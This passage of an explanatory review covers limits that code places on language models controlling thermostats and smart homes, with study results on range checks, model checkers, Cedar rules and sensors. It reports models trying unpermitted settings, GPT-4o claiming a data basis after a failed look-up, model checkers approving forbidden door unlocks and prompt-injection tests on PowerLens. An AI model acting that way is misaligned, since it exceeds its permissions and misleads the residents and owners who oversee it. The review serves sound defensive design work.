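This is a low rate, but it measures only whether the answers were valid. To measure comfort, the researchers used predicted mean vote, a standard formula that estimates how warm or cold people would feel. Zero is neutral, and the study counted anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as comfortable. The table shows how much of the occupied time was uncomfortable in each simulated week:

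| Place and month | Simple seasonal rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January | 62.0% | 5.4% |
| New York, January | 56.7% | 5.9% |
| Arizona, January | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Chicago, June | 18.2% | 19.6% |
| New York, June | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Arizona, June | 8.0% | 9.7% |

The model did far better than the simple rules in winter, when the rules did badly. In June it kept occupants slightly less comfortable than the rules did, but it used less energy. Almost every answer passed the range check, yet occupants would still have been uncomfortable for up to a fifth of the time. Some of this discomfort arose because the model also had to save energy, and a range check doesn't measure how well it balanced comfort against energy use.

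The researchers also ran the Arizona week in June five times. The building used an average of 304.8 kWh for heating, cooling and ventilation, 9% less than with DARLIN, an earlier controller running on the same language model. The standard deviation between runs was 0.27 kWh, compared with 35.6 kWh for DARLIN. The researchers attribute the smaller variation to the consistent structure of their prompts. DARLIN's model writes new summaries of research papers for its prompts at each step, and these can vary.

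Running the model cost about $13 a week, which would be expensive for a single thermostat. The study didn't include a version without the checks or a test in a real building.

### When a language model does the checking

In both of these systems, ordinary code compares each number with its limit. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this comparison instead. It saves battery power on Android phones by adjusting 18 settings, including screen brightness, location accuracy and the processor's power mode. The right settings depend on what the user is doing. For example, turning off GPS saves power but is a bad idea while someone is following a map.

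Whenever the user switches apps, or every five minutes, the system sends four requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash:

1. Work out what the user is doing.
2. Propose new settings.
3. Check each proposal against the phone's permitted values and a list of safety rules.
4. Write the commands that will apply the approved settings.

The phone then runs the commands and reads the settings back. Some of the rules are simple ranges, such as a brightness of 0 to 4,096. Others depend on the situation. For example, high-accuracy location must stay on during navigation, and brightness can't exceed 512 when the battery is below 10%.

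The researchers wrote the safety rules in propositional dynamic logic, a formal notation for what must be true after an action. They describe the result as a deterministic guarantee, meaning that the same input always gets the same verdict. But a language model reads the rules and decides whether a proposal satisfies them, so the notation alone can't guarantee consistent verdicts.

The check worked well all the same. These are the percentages of actions that broke a safety rule, including tests in which the researchers added harmful instructions to the prompt:

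| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 17.0% | 0.59% |
| Harmful instructions | 24.5% | 1.6% |

The check didn't make the system noticeably less useful. The complete system used 38.8% less energy than an unmodified phone and matched users' preferred settings 81.7% of the time, slightly more often than it did without the check. The preferences came from five invented users whose tastes GPT-5.4 had helped define, so the match rate is weaker evidence than the energy measurements.

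Ten real people also used the system for two weeks. They reversed 25.7% of its changes on the first day and 4.9% on the last, as it learned what they liked. When a user changed a setting by hand, ordinary code detected the change and stopped the model from undoing it for the rest of that app session. Nine of the ten wanted to keep using the system.

### What a model loses as a checker

Fixed code would probably have prevented most or all of the remaining 0.59% of violations. Feng and colleagues blame unusual combinations of settings that their rules don't cover. But they define a violation as an action that breaks one of the written hard rules, and a program that compares a brightness of 600 with a limit of 512 will get the right answer every time. The remaining errors could also add up. The researchers estimate about 80 rounds of decisions a day, so if each round changed five settings, the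 phone would break a rule about twice a day:

80 × 5 × 0.0059 = 2.4

A check that relies on a language model can also give different results when the model changes. The researchers tried eight models in the system and disqualified GPT-4o mini because it applied the wrong category of rules when checking proposals. Anyone using such a check should test it again after every model update, whereas a comparison in code stays the same until somebody edits it.

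Another weakness is that the model writes the final commands after the check, so a mistake at that stage could send the phone an unapproved value. Reading the setting back would reveal the mistake, but only after the phone had applied it. It would be safer for code to check the final command or to write it from the approved value.

The proposals also include a written reason for each change. A persuasive reason could influence a language model's verdict, but it has no effect on a comparison between two numbers. The model's check also takes an average of 2.4 seconds, much longer than a direct comparison of 23 and 24 would take.

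A language model is more useful when a rule depends on what somebody is doing. The system identified the general type of activity correctly 83% of the time, so fixed code that relied on this classification would also sometimes apply the wrong rules. One solution would be to have code identify a navigation app by name and apply the GPS rule, and to let the model add restrictions but not remove any. The hallway thermostat doesn't need this, because code can check all its limits by comparing one number with another.

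### Checking a command by predicting its effect

A range check examines a command but not its result. A program can also simulate the command before running it, much as Østensen and colleagues' models tested plans on an equation, and reject the command if the predicted result is bad.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters, from 0 to 0.3 W each, to keep their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. Other language-model agents reviewed each proposed setting. The first predicted whether it would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and the second checked the power limit. If a proposal failed, the system explained the problem and asked for a new one.

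After a fixed number of attempts, the system used the best proposal it had, so a heater could receive a command that had never passed the temperature check. The researchers' general design has a stronger rule, under which a cautious fallback or a human operator takes over.

The researchers compared the models with a PID controller, a standard formula that sets the power from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. These are the average temperature errors, in degrees:

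| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | Not tested | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 2.12 |

No model matched the standard controller, although all of these models are now old. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had to revise its proposals 39 times because of the temperature check and 20 times because of the power limit. It took an average of 34 seconds to settle on a command, although each command was meant to last only 30 seconds. The heaters kept running meanwhile, so the temperatures in the prompt became outdated, which led to further revisions. In most of the simulated tests, the researchers avoided this by pausing the heaters while the model worked.

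The models also made poor predictions. In one example, a language model predicted that a heater would warm by 3.74 °C between the 3rd and the 30th second, about seven times the 0.53 °C given by an accurate calculation. In other examples, a model ignored heat escaping into the surrounding air, or gave both heaters the same power although one was already hotter. A check that relied on such predictions could reject a good command or approve a bad one. Vyas and Mercangöz recommend checking the models' predictions against a validated simulation. Ordinary code can run such a simulation, and for a home it could use the simple heat-balance equation given earlier.

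The instructions for the power check state the limit in a confusing way. The main prompt gives the heaters' output range as 0 to 1 W but also requires the output to stay between 0 and 0.3 W. The checking agent's stated goal is to keep the output at or below 30, with no unit, which may mean 30% of one watt. Its task is to run a validation tool and report the true-or-false result. The tool presumably makes the comparison correctly, so passing its result through a language model adds a chance of error and no extra protection.

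### A command based on missing data

Some bad commands use permitted values but aren't supported by good evidence. In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), GPT-4o controlled the heater and fan in a small physical greenhouse. In one test, it had to warm the air from 28.4 to 31 °C, guided by records from an earlier experiment.

The model found the experiment in the database, but its search for the temperature records failed. It set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan anyway, and gave historical data as the basis for the decision. The air outside was 22.6 °C, so the fan was cooling the greenhouse while the heater was running.

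Both settings were within their limits. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a person who looked at the retrieved data and the explanation would quickly have seen the problem. Code could also catch it by holding any command that depends on a failed look-up. A home assistant could use the same rule when it can't read the thermostat.

### Use in real buildings

Very few published studies have let a language model control the climate of an occupied building. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to March 2026. Nearly half were about computer models of buildings' energy use, and only 15 were mainly about control. The evidence in those 15 came from:

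| Type of test | Control studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 12 |
| Past data from a real building | 1 |
| Short trial in a real building | 2 |

The two reports of real trials covered the same office. The reviewers also found that a study of a hospital's cooling system, presented as a field study, had tested the controller in a simulation based on the hospital's equipment.

Of the 66 studies, the reviewers found four that described short trials in real buildings, covering three separate installations. Two of the installations tested early versions of user interfaces, such as one for asking questions about sensor data. No study reported sustained, routine use, and the reviewers judged no system ready for the industry to adopt.

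The office trial, called Office-in-the-Loop, involved 30 workers and lasted about seven and a half weeks over two periods. A language model used sensor readings, overhead thermal images and feedback from the workers to choose heating and cooling setpoints. With the language model alone, the system used 47.9% less energy and improved comfort by 26.4%.

Neubauer and colleagues describe the office trial as human-in-the-loop, with workers' feedback as a safeguard. Feedback protects less than a confirmation step, because people can complain about a setting only after they have felt its effect. It suits an office, where a poor setpoint causes mild discomfort, but it would be a bad way to protect a vaccine freezer.

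In most of the other studies, a person would decide whether to follow the model's advice or would review its work before using it. Four studies let the model's commands take effect without approval, all in low-risk uses such as comfort settings. None gave a model unsupervised control where a mistake could endanger people or critical equipment.

The reviewers found that the control prototypes lacked a formal layer of limits between the model and the equipment. They recommend fixed limits outside the model, a fallback controller that works without it, and a log of the model's outputs and any human overrides. Joo and Kim's plant had fixed limits outside the model and logged every command, but their study appeared after the review.

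The review probably underestimates how far the technology has advanced, because it excludes preprints, product demonstrations and anything published after March 2026. It also doesn't cover consumer assistants, which already control thermostats in ordinary homes. One person classified all the studies.

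## How tight the limits should be

A tighter change cap stops more of a model's mistakes, but it also blocks more requests that people meant. For example, the cumulative cap on Joo and Kim's plant nearly ruled out the warming the researchers had asked for. The right size depends on how often the model is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and what the code does with a command it stops.

### An invented example

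Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 commands to a thermostat. Residents wanted 980 of them, and the other 20 are errors. The owner is choosing between a change cap of 2 °C and one of 4 °C:

| | 2 °C cap | 4 °C cap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 15 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 11 |
| Legitimate requests interrupted | 50 | 10 |
| Share of interventions that were justified | 23% | 47% |

The last row divides the errors stopped by all the interventions:

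15/(15 + 50) = 23%, and 9/(9 + 10) = 47%

The 4 °C cap looks better on that row, which doesn't count the errors that got through. Lowering the cap from 4 to 2 °C stops six more errors but interrupts 40 more legitimate requests, so the lower cap is better only if those six errors would do more harm than the 40 interruptions.

An interruption costs more when the code refuses the command than when it asks for approval. Say a refusal costs the resident 60 seconds, because they have to rephrase the request or walk to the thermostat, and a question costs 5 seconds. The code has to ask about the errors it catches as well as the legitimate requests. These are the total costs in seconds, for three levels of harm:

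| Harm of one missed error | No cap | 2 °C, refuses | 4 °C, refuses | 2 °C, asks | 4 °C, asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 600 | 3,150 | 930 | 475 | 425 |
| 120 seconds | 2,400 | 3,600 | 1,920 | 925 | 1,415 |
| 600 seconds | 12,000 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 3,325 | 6,695 |

Having no cap is better than refusing requests that exceed one if errors are trivial. If errors are serious, the tight cap is best whether the system refuses those requests or asks about them first. In the middle row, the better cap is 4 °C if the system refuses and 2 °C if it asks. The tight cap becomes the better choice once an error amounts to more than 400 seconds of lost time if the system refuses, or about 38 seconds if it asks.

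The figures for asking are based on a resident who catches every error. If the resident catches only half, the break-even point for questions doubles to about 77 seconds, for the same reason that inattention weakened the ask-or-act rule.

A limit that suits one model may also be too tight for a more accurate one. If the errors fell from 20 to 5 per 1,000 commands, and the 2 °C cap still stopped three quarters of them, only about 7% of its interventions would be justified.

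### How much people change their thermostats

Thermostat records give some idea of where to set the cap. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed data from about 27,000 homes with ecobee thermostats, focusing on people who lived alone. The median manual change was about 2 °F (1.1 °C), so a 2 °C cap would allow more than half of such changes in one step.

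The records cover changes made by hand or through an app, and spoken requests may differ. The size of a single change also understates how far people move the setting in total. More than half of the manual changes overrode a setting the same person had chosen earlier, and about 20% of users made several more changes in a row after the first.

Kane and Sharma also measured how soon people at home corrected a setting they disliked. Half of the 2 °F corrections came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8 °F (4.4 °C) corrections came within 15 to 17 minutes. A large mistake in an occupied room may therefore be short-lived, but it can last all night if everyone is asleep, or all week if they are away. This is one reason to make limits stricter at those times.

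### Legitimate large changes

Suppose a family turned the hallway down to 16 °C before going out and wants it at 22 °C when they get home. With a cap of 2 °C per command, they have to ask three times, for 18, 20 and 22 °C. With the hallway's hourly cap of 3 °C as well, they need four commands and just over an hour.

Users may not lose much warmth, because with an on/off boiler the cap makes no difference until the hallway reaches 19 °C. The bigger inconvenience is having to remember to ask again.

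Ordinary advice on saving energy includes changes of this size. The US Department of Energy suggests turning a thermostat back 7 to 10 °F (about 4 to 6 °C) for eight hours a day, which can save up to 10% a year on heating and cooling. Returning the hallway thermostat to its normal setting afterward would break both of its change limits every day. Heat pumps are an exception to this advice, because a large increase in the setting can turn on their less efficient backup heaters.

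An owner can keep the cap and still allow the evening change. The household's schedule can make the change, since the cap is meant to limit the model. The code can also let the model return the thermostat to any temperature the schedule normally uses at that hour. If neither is possible, a single request for approval, such as "Change the hallway from 16 to 22 °C?", is much less trouble than four commands, but the hourly cap would then have to allow approved exceptions too.

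### When the safe range moves

The lowest safe setting depends on the weather. Southwest Metropolitan Water and Sanitation District's *Preventing and thawing frozen pipes* (2023) advises customers to keep the thermostat at 55 °F (12.8 °C) or higher when they are away, and at 60 °F (15.6 °C) or higher when it is below 0 °F (−18 °C) outside. The State of Indiana's *Preventing frozen pipes* also gives 55 °F as the minimum for travellers.

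No single minimum is right for both weeks. The hallway's minimum of 16 °C satisfies both figures, while the 14 °C minimum in Hewitt's gatekeeper satisfies only the milder one. But 16 °C is needlessly high for an empty house in mild weather, when 13 °C would protect the pipes and use less energy.

The right range also depends on which people and animals are in the home. A night setting that suits healthy adults may be too cold for a newborn or someone who is ill. A rule that turns off the cooling when the residents leave saves energy, but it could endanger a dog left indoors on a hot day. The owner can edit the limits each time the occupants change, but people forget, and a guest may not know the limits exist.

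### A rule about time and presence

The alternative is a rule that reads the circumstances. In *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), Windley describes such rules for OpenClaw, an AI agent, connected to Home Assistant. They are written in Cedar, a language from Amazon for stating who may do what. One of them lets the agent warm or cool the main bedroom in the evening before anyone goes up to bed. It would work like this:

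1. The agent proposes a call to set the temperature of the bedroom heat pump.
2. A program outside the model holds the call and adds two facts, whether someone is home and the current hour.
3. Cedar checks that the request comes from this agent, that the action is setting a temperature, and that the device is the bedroom heat pump.
4. Cedar checks that someone is home and that the hour is from 18 to 23, meaning from 6 p.m. until midnight.
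5. If everything matches, the rule permits the call. If anything doesn't, this rule grants nothing, and Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits.

Windley calls the design conceptual and had not yet connected the three systems, so there are no results to report.

None of the example rules limits the temperature itself, so a call to set the thermostat to 35 °C at 7 p.m. with someone home would pass. A Cedar rule could set that limit, because its conditions can refer to the values in a tool call, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. A rule that caps the size of a change would also need the program to supply the current setpoint.

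### How rules combine

Rules that are sensible individually can work badly together. According to its documentation, Cedar refuses a request if any "forbid" rule matches, and otherwise allows it if even one "permit" rule matches.

Windley's examples also include a broad rule that lets the agent control heating at any hour in four places, including the main bedroom. If an owner installed both rules, the broad one would let the agent change the bedroom heating at 3 a.m. in an empty house, and the evening rule would have no effect.

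The owner could rewrite the evening rule as a ban on bedroom changes unless someone is home and it is evening. The ban would override the broad permission, but Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate, for example because a fact is missing. If the presence sensor went offline and the program supplied no reading, Cedar would skip the ban and the broad permission would apply.

Cedar's designers chose this so that one faulty rule couldn't make an application refuse everything. Cedar's response lists any errors, so a home's code could refuse the call whenever that list isn't empty. It is simpler to keep the condition in the permission and delete the broad rule, so that a missing reading leaves the agent with no permission.

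### Rules tied to who is home

*From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses ten safety rules to test a simulated room with a heater, an air conditioner, a window and other devices. Most of the rules depend on whether the residents are at home, asleep or away. For example, the heater must be on if people are home or asleep and the room is below 16 °C, and the window must be closed if they are away.

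The study simulated the room using real weather data from 2018 to 2023, with older language models acting as the residents. Without the limits, rule violations were more common in cold months, so a test in spring could have missed the problem.

The rules also show how easily a condition can go wrong. The researchers wrote each one in words and as a logical formula. In words, the ninth rule turns the heater off when the room is above a maximum temperature and nobody is home. The formula has "or" in place of "and". With the study's maximum of 32 °C, the two versions differ like this:

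| Situation | Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody home, room at 33 °C | Heater off | Heater off |
| Somebody home, room at 33 °C | No restriction | Heater off |
| Nobody home, room at 10 °C | No restriction | Heater off |
| Somebody home, room at 18 °C | No restriction | No restriction |

The third row is the dangerous one, because its formula would keep the heater off in an empty house in midwinter. Another rule, as worded, requires the humidifier to be on when the air is too humid, although its formula has the opposite condition. Mistakes like these are easy to overlook in a list of ten rules, whereas a reversed range limit would be obvious the first time somebody asked for 20 °C.

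### What the sensors can tell

A rule about presence also depends on detecting it. Kane and Sharma cite figures for motion sensors, which correctly detected people only 33% of the time and reported someone in an empty space 3% of the time. If a home is occupied half the time, 100 readings would divide roughly like this:

| | Sensor detects someone | Sensor detects nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody home | 16.5 | 33.5 |
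| Nobody home | 1.5 | 48.5 |

About 41% of the "nobody" readings would come from an occupied home:

33.5/(33.5 + 48.5) = 0.41

Kane and Sharma reduced the problem by treating gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections as time at home. That helps when someone is reading on a sofa but not when someone is asleep. Sensors can also detect people who aren't there, as in Windley's example of a presence sensor that counts a dog as a person.

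When a sensor is unreliable, the safest approach is to set rules so that its errors do less harm. A rule that lowers the heating should require strong evidence that the house is empty, and even then it should keep the house warm enough to protect the pipes.

### How well such rules can work

Code can reliably apply complicated conditions once somebody has written them correctly. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, built a guard for requests that one AI agent sends to another, such as "unlock the front door". The guard allows unlocking only if a current permission names the requesting agent, the home is not in vacation or lockdown mode, and evidence less than 30 seconds old shows that a resident is present. It refuses the request if a reading is missing or out of date.

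The researchers wrote five sets of rules for locks, a garage door, a siren and a camera, and ran the guard on a small computer in a smart-home testbed with no real devices connected. The guard blocked all 682 requests that broke a rule and allowed all 150 that satisfied every rule, typically deciding in about a millisecond.

Language models did much worse at applying the front-door rules. Six setups of open models, used only as checkers, approved 18% of forbidden requests on average. One of them, Gemma 31B, also blocked 40% of legitimate requests. With its reasoning mode on, Gemma blocked no legitimate requests and approved 2.5% of forbidden ones, so a good checker can make few errors, but nothing guarantees that it will block every forbidden request. The models made mistakes most often on near misses, such as a reading a second or two past the limit.

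The same models were good at writing rules in advance from policies stated in words. They produced correct rules in 28 of 30 attempts, and in all 30 after one round of error messages. But the models also loosened a rule for convenience every time the researchers asked them to. A further check therefore accepts a model's edit automatically only if it makes the rules stricter, and leaves any loosening to the owner. This would be sensible for a thermostat too, although a stricter rule may sometimes be less safe, such as a lower maximum temperature on a freezing night.

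The tests were generated from the guard's rules, so its perfect score shows that it follows those rules but not that they suit the household. When the researchers removed the two conditions about presence, the guard let through all 24 requests with old or missing evidence that anyone was home. Zhan and colleagues also acknowledge that false sensor evidence, such as a resident's stolen phone near the door, would get past the guard.

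More conditions take more work to test. A range limit needs a few tests around each end, but seven conditions can fail in 127 combinations (2⁷ − 1), and the researchers checked all of them.

### Mistakes that no numeric limit catches

A temperature limit won't stop a command that sets the wrong bedroom to a reasonable 21 °C. The code could check which room the microphone is in, and hold a command for a different room if the resident didn't name a room. A spoken confirmation such as "The bedroom is now at 21 °C" would at least let the resident hear the mistake.

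A wrong value within the range is a similar problem, although code can catch one kind of mistake. If the tool requires the model to state a direction as well as a temperature, the code can reject a call that says "warmer" but gives a setpoint below the current one.

Two permitted commands can also conflict. Heating the hallway to 22 °C is fine, and so is opening the window, but doing both wastes heat. Detecting this conflict requires a rule that covers both devices. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car assistant whose written policy is to close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. A model translates the policy into a checkable rule beforehand, and code then checks how far each window is open. If the front windows are 25% and 100% open and the rear ones 0% and 10%, the code sends the assistant instructions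 to close the driver's and front passenger's windows.

A home rule about heating and open windows would have to apply whichever comes first, because the resident might turn up the heating and then open a window. It should probably wait a few minutes before acting, since people open windows briefly to air a room. Each such rule covers one known conflict, and a home with many devices has a great many possible pairs of devices.

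### Automations that keep going

An automation is a stored instruction that runs by itself at a set time or when a sensor reading reaches a certain value. If a model can write automations, a single mistake can lead to weeks of commands that the limits permit.

Hewitt tried this with Qwen2.5. Told to "make it cosy in the evening", the model wrote a routine for 18:00 to 22:00 that set the heating to 21 °C and the humidifier to 60%, among other changes. Each value is within the gatekeeper's limits. If the speaker meant only that evening, the routine would run for 112 unwanted hours over the next four weeks.

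Another request was to turn the heat off when it's hot inside. The model's routine switches the heating off above 25 °C but never switches it back on, so one warm afternoon could leave the house unheated until somebody felt cold and turned the heating on again.

These were demonstrations, and Hewitt notes that the gatekeeper would need new rules to check automations. Caps in code between the model and the smart home platform also don't apply to automations the platform runs, because their commands never pass through that code.

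An owner who allows automations should have the code check them when the model writes them and again each time they run. A person should approve each new automation, and an end date would limit the damage from forgotten ones. Alternatively, the owner can give the model no tool for making lasting changes. Windley's examples include a ban of this kind on disabling automations and reconfiguring the system.

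### The case for narrow tools

One argument for narrow tools, made by Windley, is that an agent will use any available tool that helps it reach its goal. In Windley's example, an agent told to make the house comfortable unlocks a door to let in some air. Joo and Kim's models behaved a little like this when they tried settings they weren't permitted to use, although most of those attempts were reasonable.

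Permissions also grow. An owner might start with the lights, then add the thermostats, and later the garage door and the vacation mode. Each step seems small, but Windley warns that the agent can end up with close to an administrator's control of the home. A short list of tools makes that growth visible, and the list stays the same when the company behind the assistant replaces the model.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for enforced limits. Zhan and colleagues gave models the complete written policy for unlocking and a tool to read the state of the home, but the models still carried out 25% of forbidden requests. In nearly all of those cases, the model had looked up the facts that made the request forbidden.

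### The case for wider access

The best argument against tight limits is that they make some useful jobs impossible. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez wrote 50 test cases for agents meant to help when a smart home breaks, covering problems such as power failures, offline devices, sensors that disagree and automations that stop halfway. An agent that can only set temperatures and switch lights can't repair a failed automation.

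Home Assistant's standard interface for language models leaves out administrative tasks, and the researchers rejected it as "very limited". They connected their agents to a more general interface, which the agents used to control lights, check devices and write working automations. For people who find Home Assistant hard to maintain, these abilities could be more useful than a voice command for the thermostat.

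This wider access still had firm limits. The agents used a temporary access token that a person could cancel at any time. They couldn't reach the operating system or network settings, and the researchers connected no critical devices. When the researchers asked for restricted information, the agents tried to get it with the tools they had, but failed.

So far the benefit is modest. On the repair tasks, no model averaged more than 49% on F1, the measure that gives partial credit, and agents that worked step by step did little better than models that answered once. The researchers chose their models partly for low cost, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. Still, these results are a weak reason to give up a limit that works.

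The two sides disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. For everyday heating, a narrow tool does nearly everything a resident needs, and wider access mostly adds risk. Maintenance needs broad access to information, but the agent can propose a repair and let the owner apply it. Even read-only access poses a privacy risk, since a record of when the bedroom is occupied each night is sensitive.

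### The two rates an owner needs

To choose between limits, an owner needs to know how often each one blocks something the resident wanted, and how often it lets an error through:

needless block rate = legitimate requests blocked / all legitimate requests

missed error rate = errors let through / all errors

In the invented example, the 2 °C cap has a needless block rate of 5.1% and a missed error rate of 25%, compared with 1.0% and 55% for the 4 °C cap. Either rate is misleading alone, because a cap could bring the first to zero by blocking nothing or the second to zero by blocking everything. Hewitt's interception rate of about 9% counts all blocked commands, whether or not they were errors, so it differs from both.

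Robot builders have the same difficulty. Julio's *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* is a forum post about a similar checking layer. In a reply, another developer asks for the false-alarm rate of anything that blocks commands. That developer's own safety check goes off in about 4% of harmless episodes. At the same rate per command, a home with 20 commands a day would have about 290 needless interruptions a year.

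An owner can estimate the rates by having the code record what each cap would have blocked, while enforcing only the range limit. If the resident reverses a change within about half an hour, the command was probably an error. The owner can then test caps of 2, 3 and 4 °C against the record. The owner should do this before enforcing any cap, because people stop making requests that they expect the assistant to refuse, and the needless blocks then disappear from the record.

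One household will struggle to collect enough errors to estimate how often a cap misses them. The people living alone in Kane and Sharma's data changed their thermostats about 0.9 times a day, so 1,000 commands would take about three years. Even then, missing 5 errors out of 20 would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 11% to 47%. The rate of needless blocks can be estimated much more precisely, at roughly 4% to 7% in the example. Companies that run assistants in many homes could measure both rates within days and publish them for each size of cap.
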